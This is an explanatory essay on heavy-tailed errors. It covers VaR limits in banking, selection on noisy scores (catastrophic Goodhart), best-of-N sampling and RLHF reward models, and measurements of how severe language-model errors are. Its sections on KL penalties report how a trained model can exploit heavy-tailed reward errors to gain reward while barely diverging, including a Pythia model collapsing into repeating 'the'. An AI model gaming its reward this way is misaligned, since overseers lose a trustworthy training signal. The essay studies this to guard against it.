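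The multiplier needed also depends on how heavy the tail is. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that a bank's VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses are normal, the VaR needs to be about 13% or 14% higher to cover 99%, which is close to the multiplier's 13% rise from 1.50 to 1.70. It would need to be 26% higher with a Pareto tail of index 3, and 88% higher with an index of 1.1. The Committee acknowledges that fat tails may require larger increases and says this concern influenced its choice of multipliers.

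### How a VaR limit can move losses into the tail

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor would respond to a limit on VaR. She wants to maximise the expected utility of her final wealth, but the probability that it ends below some floor must be at most α. She can trade continuously, which in effect lets her buy or sell insurance against any state of the economy.

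Insurance is most expensive for the worst states. Because the limit lets her finish below the floor with probability α, she saves the most money by leaving those states uninsured. Her best plan has three parts:

- In good states, she follows the same kind of plan as an investor with no limit, but with somewhat less wealth, because she has paid for insurance.
- In moderately bad states, her insurance brings her exactly to the floor.
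- In the worst states, which have a total probability of α, she has no insurance. She ends up poorer than she would have been without the limit, because she has spent money on insuring the moderately bad states.

In one of their illustrations, the floor is 90% of starting wealth, α is 1% and the horizon is a year. Their formulas imply that she would finish below the floor about 28% of the time without the limit and 1% of the time with it. But in the worst 1% of cases, she keeps an average of 35% of her starting wealth with the limit, compared with 40% without it. With the limit, she never finishes with between 40% and 90% of her starting wealth.

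In this example, the limit still cuts the average shortfall below the floor from about 5% of starting wealth to about 0.5%, counting years without a shortfall as zero. But it makes the worst 1% of outcomes worse, and a supervisor who wants to prevent bankruptcies has most reason to worry about those.

The investor also takes more risk when her wealth has fallen and she is in danger of missing the floor but could still reach it. She then holds more shares than she would without the limit because, like the losing football team, she has more to gain than to lose from variance.

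Basak and Shapiro suggested limiting expected loss instead, by capping the present value of losses below the floor. The investor then partly insures against the worst states, and ends up with more wealth in them than she would with no limit. She also never holds a larger share of her wealth in stocks than she would with no limit. They found that, for reasonable parameter values, expected losses can be several times larger under a VaR limit than under a limit on expected loss.

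The evidence that this happens at real banks is weak. Basak and Shapiro offered their model as a possible explanation for the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, when many of them appeared to be using VaR. In other theoretical work, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that investors who manage their VaR tend to make markets calmer, but in some cases raise the probability of extreme losses. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps, which reduce the problem by pushing the investor towards insuring against all bad states.

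### What expected shortfall changed

The international rules now base capital on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which reflects the disaster insurer's payouts. It is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days, and these include all the payout days, which are 0.4% of the total. The insurer's expected shortfall is about 0.4/2.5 = 16% of the payout, before subtracting premiums, while its 99% VaR is zero.

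This works only if the bank's model includes the disaster, and the checks on models are still mostly counts. A trading desk loses permission to use its own model after more than 12 breaches of its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 of its 97.5% VaR. The insurer's single breach a year would not come close. (Whether forecasts of expected shortfall can be scored directly is a separate question.)

A second test compares the daily profits and losses in the desk's risk model with those from revaluing its positions at market prices. One part of this test correlates the ranks of the two series. The other measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A single day out of 250 can change that gap by at most 0.004, however large that day's discrepancy is. A desk stays in the green zone as long as the gap is below 0.09. The rules also add a separate capital charge for risks that banks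 cannot model reliably, which may cover some of what the tests miss.

The new rules are also not yet fully in effect in the largest markets. US regulators proposed replacing their VaR-based measure with expected shortfall in March 2026, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules on 1 December (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). The European Commission plans to apply the rules from January 2027, but with a multiplier that offsets any rise in capital requirements until the end of 2029, according to the industry association AFME (2026). EU governments and the European Parliament had six months from June 2026 to veto this plan (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026).

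The breach count may never apply to many trading desks. In *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, Wilkes (2026) reported that risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of internal models, even after further reform. For desks that don't use internal models, capital depends on a standard formula set by regulators.

### Selection without intent

A manager who sells disaster insurance may believe he is good at his job. Foster and Young distinguish a con artist, who knows he cannot beat the market, from an unskilled manager, who wrongly thinks he can. Both can produce the same returns, and their investors suffer the same losses.

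Suppose 1,000 funds open. Fifty have skilled managers who beat the market by 10% every year. Another hundred make the options bet described above, and their managers mistake the premiums for skill. The other 850 match the market. After five years, investors keep only the funds that have beaten the market by 10% every year. All fifty skilled managers qualify, and on average so do about 62 of the hundred option sellers. More than half of the surviving funds therefore have unskilled managers, even though nobody took a risk to win a reward. After twenty years, about 15 of the hundred option sellers would remain.

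A buyer who compares pass rates can make the same mistake with machines. At a tolerance of 10, she would choose System B for its higher pass rate, even though its failures are far larger. This can happen even if nobody designed B to accept rare, enormous errors in exchange for a higher pass rate.

Gaming and selection need different remedies. A contract like Makarov and Plantin's can discourage a manager from gambling on purpose, but it will not change the behaviour of one who doesn't know she is gambling. To avoid selecting her, investors have to look at what she holds and estimate how much it could lose.

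## Does choosing whatever scores above a cut-off still choose quality?

Investors who keep only funds above a target return select on a score that mixes skill with luck. Employers who interview everyone above a test mark do the same, as do engineers who generate many answers with a language model and keep those that another model rates highly. Whether a stricter cut-off improves quality depends largely on how rare large errors in the score are. If they are rare enough, raising the cut-off keeps improving the selection, but if errors are heavy-tailed, a very high cut-off mostly selects large errors, and average quality falls back to that of the whole pool. Both results assume that error is independent of quality, and much can change when it isn't.

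### Quality plus error

Let V be a candidate's true quality, X the error, and U = V + X the proxy score, which we measure in place of quality. If we accept every candidate with a score of at least t, their average quality is E[V | U ≥ t].

Suppose first that quality V and error X are independent and both standard normal. Candidates with a score of exactly t then have an average quality of t/2. A score of 10 could come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or from a quality of 0 and an error of 10. The probability density of a combination is proportional to exp(−(V² + X²)/2), so the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second.

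Now suppose the error follows a Pareto law with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 3. The error exceeds 10 about once in 1,000 candidates. Quality exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million, and even then the candidate would need a sizeable error to reach 10. So a candidate that scores above 10 almost always has ordinary quality and a very large error.

The table compares the two kinds of error when each score selects the same share of candidates. The average quality of the whole pool is 0.

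| Share selected | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, Pareto errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 9.5% | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 2.8% | 1.62 | 1.11 |
| 1.1% | 1.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.11% | 2.37 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 3.50 | 0.03 |

Judged on the whole pool, the score with Pareto errors looks better than the other. Its correlation with quality is 0.76, against 0.71. It is also better for picking the top 30%, and is worse only when selection is strict.

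### Two theorems about high cut-offs

Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both results. In their Theorem 5, the selected quality E[V | U ≥ t] returns to the unselected average E[V] as t grows, provided that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2 for two independent errors, so one of them dominates a very large sum, as with the two strangers' fortunes.
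- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) must tend to zero.

They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the selected candidates are no better than random ones, not that they are worse.

By contrast, Theorem 6 gives conditions under which selected quality grows without limit as the cut-off rises. As before, V and X must be independent and V must have a finite mean. In addition, V must have no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) must tend to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this last condition. Exponential errors are light-tailed but don't meet it, because their ratio is constant, so light tails alone aren't enough for this theorem.

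The results differ because the form of the error determines how much a little extra quality helps a candidate pass. With a cut-off of 10, a candidate of quality 2 needs an error of 8, while a candidate of quality 0 needs an error of 10. If errors are normal, the better candidate is about 80 million times as likely to pass. If they have the Pareto tail above, it is only about twice as likely to pass, and at a cut-off of 100 it is only 6% more likely, so we can infer almost nothing about quality from a pass.

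### Choosing the best of many answers

Engineers often select this way without setting an explicit cut-off. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers, and a reward model, which is trained to score answers, selects the one with the highest score. A larger N works like a stricter cut-off. With N = 64, the selected answer's score is in the top 1% of possible scores almost half the time.

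Kwa and colleagues simulated this with N up to 65,536. When the error's variance was finite, they set the standard deviation of quality to twice that of error. With normal errors, the winner's quality kept rising as N grew. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it usually began to fall at some N between 100 and 1,000. With Lévy errors, which are extremely heavy-tailed, selection never clearly helped.

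Quality often has a ceiling. An answer to a maths problem, for example, cannot be more than correct. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for errors that are independent of quality. As N grows, the winner's quality approaches the ceiling if errors are normal, but returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. If errors have an exponential tail, it levels off between the average and the ceiling.

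A test can miss the decline if N is too small. In one simulation, errors followed a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed but closely resembles a normal distribution near its centre. Quality was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average.

### Weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law

After applying a cut-off, a manager may still prefer the highest scorers among those who passed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied whether this makes sense by calculating the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is near zero, so that pushing the score further is useless, and strong if it is negative, so that pushing further does harm.

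With normal errors, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. When quality is uniform between 0 and 1, exponential errors make the correlation exactly zero above a certain cut-off, and power-law errors make it negative.

Power-law errors have this effect because the larger the error a candidate needs to pass, the further it tends to overshoot the cut-off. If the tail index is 3, errors above any level x average 1.5x. Suppose the cut-off is 10. A candidate of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and such errors average 15, so its average score when it passes is 15. A candidate of quality 4 needs an error of at least 6, and such errors average 9, so its average score when it passes is only 13, lower than that of the worse candidate.

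Heavy-tailed errors are harmless if quality has a sufficiently heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among top scorers tends to 1. A publisher who ranks novels by a noisy estimate of sales can trust a very high estimate if huge sales are much more common than equally large errors.

They also suggest a rule of thumb for how strict selection can safely be. If the correlation between score and quality in the whole pool is ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, that minimum share is 14%, and selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from a model in which quality has a ceiling, and it is much too strict for the Pareto example above. The correlation there is 0.76, which gives a minimum share of 87%,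 yet quality was still improving when the share fell from 30% to 10%.

### When error depends on quality

All these results assume that error is independent of quality, which is often false. A reward model may be well calibrated on ordinary answers and badly wrong about strange ones.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a high cut-off fails to select for quality even though the errors are light-tailed. Quality is standard normal. Candidates with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else is measured perfectly. The average error is zero at every level of quality. A score of 10 requires either a quality of 10, which is ten standard deviations above the mean, or a mediocre candidate with an error of about five standard deviations. The second is vastly more likely, so a high cut-off selects mediocre candidates and average quality returns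 to zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The average quality of those who pass a high cut-off m is then approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

When quality and error are independent and have equal variances, this gives m/2, as before. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 and error a standard deviation of 1, average quality is 80% of a high score when quality and error are independent, 71% when their correlation is 0.5, and 100% when it is −0.5.

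Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error. Without this assumption, stricter selection can make quality steadily worse, even when every distribution is normal. For example, if quality has a standard deviation of 1, error has a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is −0.75, the formula gives −m/4, which falls as m rises.

Their second case has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest for the worst candidates. Quality is never negative and averages 1. As the cut-off m rises, the average quality of those selected falls to zero at a rate of about 1/m^α, where α is the tail index of the errors. Quality falls faster when the tail is lighter, because when extreme errors are rarer, only worse candidates can produce them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built an example in which the average quality of those selected falls without limit, even though errors average zero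 and have the same variance at every level of quality, and only the heaviness of their tail changes with quality.

Real reward models show a dependence of this sort. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score answers to maths and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each combination of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer then catches up with the best correct one when N is about

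exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 answers. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it takes about 3,000. Yano and colleagues use the formula to stop sampling early, estimating the two groups from the scores alone. On problems where extra sampling did harm, this improved accuracy and saved computation.

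### Why a KL penalty can fail

Reward models are also used in training, where the pressure on the score can be much greater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores then serve as the reward for training a language model by reinforcement learning. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

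average reward − τ × KL(P‖Q)

Here Q gives the original model's probability for each answer, P gives the trained model's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the trained model becomes more likely to produce answers that the original would rarely have produced.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a model can gain reward with almost no penalty. Suppose that errors in the reward have the Pareto tail used above, and that training raises the probability of an error above t from 1/t³ to 1/t. Such errors average 1.5t, so this adds between 1.3 and 1.5 to the average reward for any t of at least 10. As t grows and these errors become rarer and larger, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, from 0.37 at t = 10 to 0.013 at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000.

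The penalty shrinks as t grows because KL weights the logarithm of the change in an answer's probability by how often the trained model gives that answer. Here the probability has risen by a factor of t², whose logarithm is 2 log t, and the trained model gives these answers with probability 1/t, so the penalty is about (2 log t)/t. With normal errors, the logarithm would grow like t²/2, and the penalty for raising the probability of these answers to 1/t would grow with t.

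Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some trained model achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If true quality is light-tailed, such a model is no better than the original in the limit. But if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal model's quality grow without limit.

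The first theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case quality might improve. They deliberately produced the failure by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Halfway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and its reward exceeded a billion. Training had adjusted the penalty throughout to keep the KL divergence near a target. Clipping the reward would have prevented this.

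### The tails of real reward models

The available measurements suggest that ordinary reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. The first model's scores were approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, but its results on random tokens were ambiguous.

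Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, but the sequence was so improbable that the KL divergence would exceed 13. With a heavy-tailed reward, a small KL divergence could produce a large increase instead. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

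Later work suggests the same. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model's scores on competition maths had skewed distributions with several peaks, but that the top 20% closely followed a normal curve. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also says that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating a tail index for each prompt and selecting more cautiously when the index is high. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so the index describes how scores become rarer near 1, not how large errors can get.

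These measurements are all of scores, not errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and they do not show whether errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising a reward model too hard reduced true quality, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

Gui and colleagues tested whether high-scoring answers were more likely to be correct, using 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as average. The six exceptions were all in Python programming. In one, the program that a Starling 7B model scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program chosen at random.

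The spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help. The rate at which the reward model ranked correct answers above wrong ones was a very good predictor, nearly as good as the rate of correct answers among the top scorers. The failure was rare in these tests, and engineers could find it only by checking answers.

### A penalty that grows with rare, large changes

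Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which for an order ρ above 1 is

D_ρ(P‖Q) = (1/(ρ − 1)) × log Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x))^ρ

Raising the ratio P/Q to a power heavily penalizes a large increase in the probability of a rare answer. As ρ approaches 1, the formula approaches the KL divergence. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 2.4 to 13.8, while the KL divergence falls from 0.37 to 0.00003.

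They prove that bounding the Rényi divergence bounds how far the average reward can rise, if the probability of a reward far from its average shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, up to constants. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but Pareto distributions do not. With a Pareto tail of index α, moving probability to ever rarer errors can still raise the average reward without limit despite the penalty, unless the order ρ of the divergence is greater than α/(α − 1). Order 2 is enough for an index of 3, but an index of 1.1, like that of System B's failures, would need an order above 11.

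To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had to create heavy tails. They took scores from a small reward model, raised the size of each score to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10, and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, so the order of the answers stays the same but rare high scores matter far more. They used these scores to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, then evaluated the results on 128 separate prompts with a stronger reward model not used in training.

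With a KL penalty and the higher powers, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as training moved the language model further from the original. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and then levelled off. The two kinds of penalty differed in a similar way in an experiment where training searched for meaningless token sequences that fooled a reward model. Results under Rényi penalties were also stable when random heavy-tailed noise was added to the reward, but no KL run was reported for comparison.

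These results are encouraging but limited. The judge was another reward model, which may share some of the first one's mistakes. All runs also used the same penalty coefficient, and higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for the same pair of models, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. A larger KL coefficient would also provide that.

### What a pass/fail reward prevents

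An upper limit on the reward blocks this way of evading the KL penalty, which is an advantage of pass/fail scores. If every answer earns 0 or 1, an error can add at most 1. Pinsker's inequality then limits the rise in the average reward to √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.013, which allowed an extra reward of 1.5 in the Pareto example, can raise a pass rate by at most 8 percentage points.

Pass/fail scores also limit the damage from choosing among many answers. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are correct, and that an automatic check passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Two-thirds of the answers that pass are correct, so a passing answer picked at random is equally likely to be correct whether the model produced ten answers or ten thousand. Training on these scores can lower that fraction by teaching the model to produce more of the wrong answers that pass.

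The limit has to apply to each answer's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that if training squashes the average reward into a fixed range, a few enormous errors can still bring the result close to its maximum while barely increasing KL divergence.

A bounded reward also causes problems when true quality is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which should be rewarded according to its profit. If the reward is clipped, the program has no incentive to consider how far a gain or loss might exceed the limits. Clipping protects against huge errors in the reward, but it also ignores the size of real gains and losses beyond those limits. The example doesn't show how often language models make mistakes severe enough for this to matter.

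### When sellers set the cut-off

A buyer can suffer from this kind of selection without choosing a cut-off. Suppose a company estimates the value of every house in a city and offers to buy each one at its estimate. Its errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5% of the house's value. The company can truthfully advertise that its median error is 3.4% and that 68% of its estimates are within 5% of the true value.

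The company's errors in valuing houses average zero across the city, but owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers at least 2% above that. About a third of owners accept, and the company overpays them by 5.3% on average because theirs are the houses it overvalued.

If the errors instead follow a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 3 and the same median of 3.4%, the advertised figures barely change, with 66% of estimates within 5%. But the average overpayment rises by a quarter, to 6.7%. To anticipate this loss, the company would have to measure its errors on the houses it actually bought.

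## How heavy-tailed are the errors of language models in fact?

Reward models seem to have mostly light-tailed scores, but that is weak evidence about the mistakes language models make in their answers. Two 2026 studies measured the severity of such mistakes, and their results suggest that models with similar error rates can differ in how often they make severe ones. Neither study found a literal power-law tail, but both started from severity scores with a maximum, which cannot have an unlimited tail. Power laws do appear in the number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem.

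### A Richter scale for wrong answers

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 factual questions. The questions cover eight fields, such as law and biology, at five levels of difficulty. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and a third settled large disagreements. A correct answer gets 0, the wrong year for a major event gets about 2, and an invented court case gets 4.

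Wang summarised each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or more, then

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^b. When b = 1, errors become ten times rarer with each point, and when b = 0.5, only about three times rarer. A small b therefore means a heavier tail in Wang's sense. The estimate of b depends on the average severity m̄ of all errors at or above a cut-off c:

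b = 0.434 / (m̄ − c + 0.25)

Here 0.434 is log₁₀ e, and 0.25 corrects for the half-point steps.

The 21 models form 210 pairs. Using grades from a human consensus, 85 of these pairs had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that did not overlap. The count falls to 31 with the language-model judges' grades. Wang's leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both had an error rate of 0.586 but had slopes (b) of 0.655 and 1.122. Taken at face value, these slopes mean that each extra point of severity makes errors 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B.

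### The same pair with the same cut-off

The leading example is much weaker than it looks, because a statistical procedure set a separate cut-off for each model. The slope for DeepSeek-V3.2 describes all its errors of 0.5 or more, while the slope for Ministral-14B describes only errors of 2.5 or more. The table shows the formula's results for both models at the same cut-offs, using the judges' grades for about 4,000 of the questions.

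| Cut-off | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per 1,000 answers | Ministral-14B, errors per 1,000 answers | DeepSeek-V3.2, slope b | Ministral-14B, slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 587 | 586 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 208 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 69 | 100 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 11 | 18 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

The published comparison is between the 0.66 in the first row and the 1.12 in the fourth. The slopes are practically equal at cut-offs of 1.5 and 2. At 2.5 they differ by about one standard error, but they are estimated from only 44 and 73 errors. Each model made 17 errors of severity 3 or more. If anything, Ministral-14B is worse, since it made more errors of severity 1.5 or more.

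Whether larger models seem to have heavier tails also depends on the cut-off. Among the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, the rank correlation between size and b was −0.56 with separate cut-offs, so larger models appeared to have heavier tails. With a common cut-off the trend reversed, and the correlation was +0.84 at 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5. Wang's explanation for the heavier tails is that larger models make fewer small slips, but a higher fraction of their errors are catastrophic fabrications. That may be true, but the two lowest slopes in the comparison of cut-offs belong to Gemma-2-27B and Seed-OSS-36B, and those slopes describe all errors from 0.5 upwards, not the upper tail. From 1.5 upwards, both models have slopes of about 0.78, similar to those of the other dense models with more than 10 billion parameters.

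### Counting severe errors directly

Some differences between models remain when every model has the same cut-off. On the judges' grades, 22 pairs of models with similar error rates have clearly different slopes at a cut-off of 1.5, 38 at 2, and 27 at 2.5. Only 2 pairs do at a cut-off of 3, where few errors are left.

A simpler test compares how many severe errors two models made, instead of their slopes. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates that differed significantly in their number of errors of severity 3 or more, and 76 that did at severity 2.5 or more. Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B both got about 56% of the questions wrong, but the judges gave a severity of 3 or more to 371 of Gemma-3-4B's answers and only 41 of Mistral-Small-24B's. The confidence intervals for their slopes overlap, so the two models would not have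 counted as different in a comparison of b. The slope describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises above the cut-off, and doesn't measure how many there are.

These counts are better evidence than the slopes, but they depend on the judges. An expert checked 340 answers that the judges had graded 2 and found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. The second judge also often failed to return a grade for small models, and in the first 4,000 questions it graded only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's answers. Gemma-3-4B's error rate was 39% on those questions but 56% on all 10,000, while most larger models' rates hardly changed. This suggests that the grading changed. It also means that Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B had similar error rates only in the full set.

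The human evidence is more reassuring. Three raters graded 519 answers without knowing which model had written them, and their averaged grades were highly reliable. Slopes based on their grades ranked 15 models in nearly the same order as the judges' slopes, with a correlation of 0.89. The raters also found that severe and mild errors were of different kinds. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications. Among the most severe, 14% were failures of recall and 39% were fabrications.

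### Where the earthquake analogy failed

Wang tested whether a developer could predict the number of rare, severe errors from the common ones, as would be possible if the errors followed a single law. For each model, Wang fitted b to the errors on the two easiest levels and used it to predict the number of errors of severity 3 or more on the two hardest. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.44, well short of the 0.75 criterion Wang had set in advance. Only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number, and none of the 21 was too high. The slopes were about the same on easy and hard questions, averaging 0.92 and 0.96, but hard questions produced more errors at every severity, by an amount that could not be estimated from the easy questions.

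Wang fitted five kinds of curve to each model's severity scores. The best fit was a stretched exponential, which here falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential, for 13 models, a power law with a cut-off for four, and an ordinary exponential for the other four. A pure power law was never the best fit. Wang calls a model's errors heavy-tailed if they become rarer more slowly than an exponential over the available scores, and acknowledges that a scale ending at 4 cannot show what happens beyond it.

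The study also left out proprietary models and models trained to reason at length before answering, so its results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Fitting only the extremes

A curve fitted to all errors mostly describes ordinary ones, because they are the most numerous. Extreme value theory instead considers only the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. As the threshold rises, these excesses approach the same family of curves for essentially all continuous distributions, as *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) explains. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution:

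P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). With σ = 1, an excess above 10 occurs about once in 22,000 cases if ξ is 0 and once in 36 if ξ is 0.5. If ξ is −0.1, such an excess never occurs, because the largest possible excess is 10.

Wang's formula is the case ξ = 0, with σ equal to 0.434/b, so a smaller b means a larger scale, not a heavier tail in the sense of ξ. Zhou instead estimated ξ itself and tested whether it could separate models with similar average scores and similar expected shortfall in the worst tenth of cases.

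Zhou set conditions in advance for claiming such a difference. Enough scores had to exceed the threshold, the generalised Pareto curve had to fit them, and the estimate of ξ had to stay roughly the same when the threshold moved. The two models' confidence intervals also could not overlap, and their estimates of ξ had to differ by at least 0.10.

### How a difference of 0.28 disappeared

Zhou prompted each of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo with 30,000 openings of texts that might turn offensive. The classifier Detoxify then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

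In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy whose input was disturbed by random noise. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, they were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold in each condition. The standard error of a difference between two estimates is roughly (1 + ξ)√(2/n), where n is the number of scores above the threshold in each condition. In the pilot it was about 0.26, so a difference of 0.28 could easily have arisen by chance. A standard test of fit did not reveal this problem, because the curves fitted the pilot data well.

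The same formula gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. Zhou calculated this size for tails with ξ near 0. The last column adds the sizes for ξ near 0.9, which is close to the value for System B's failures in the first section.

| True difference in ξ | Scores above the threshold, per model | Prompts per model, ξ near 0 | Prompts per model, ξ near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
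| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 28,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 113,000 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 231,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 453,000 |

All these figures assume that the threshold leaves the top 5% of scores, and they are minimums for a standard test. Under Zhou's stricter conditions, true differences must be about one and a half times as large to reach the same 80%. Wang's fits used far fewer errors, between 41 and 965 per model for every cut-off of 2 or more. That can be enough to estimate a slope, but not to tell whether the tail is heavier than exponential.

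### Heavy tails that vanished with a change of scale

For the top 5% of scores, Zhou's study estimated ξ between 0.9 and 1.2 for all four models, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the generalised Pareto curve fitted only one of them acceptably. For the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's scores, the estimate was −1.01, which describes a tail that stops abruptly.

The cause was the limited range of the scores. Typical toxicity scores were around 0.003, so a score can be hundreds of times larger than usual before it reaches the maximum of 1, and in that range the distribution can resemble a power law. Near the maximum, very different texts get almost the same score. For example, an angry sports fan and a fictional killer both scored above 0.995.

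Zhou therefore replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The curve fitted the top 1% of the new scores for all four models, and the estimates of ξ ranged from −0.18 to 0.00, which means the tails are light on this scale.

Only one pair of models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, had average scores and expected shortfalls similar enough to compare as intended. Their tail estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the confidence intervals overlapped. At a different threshold, the difference was 0.139 and the pair had met the other conditions, but Zhou rejected the result because the estimate for Qwen2.5-3B varied too much between thresholds. This is weak evidence that the tails are the same, because Zhou's conditions would be met less than half the time even if the true difference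 were exactly 0.10.

Zhou also tried a severity score with no maximum, based on how improbable each text was under another language model. The generalised Pareto curve did not fit the scores for any of the models. Many of the highest scores went to stray computer code and website boilerplate, which are unusual but not harmful.

### What a capped scale cannot show

On a scale with an upper limit, such as Wang's, ξ cannot be positive, because no score can exceed the limit. If a model invents a drug dose, the answer gets the same score of 4 whether one person reads it or a hospital adopts it for all its patients. Real harm is also finite, but it can be far greater than the harm needed to reach the top of a grading scale.

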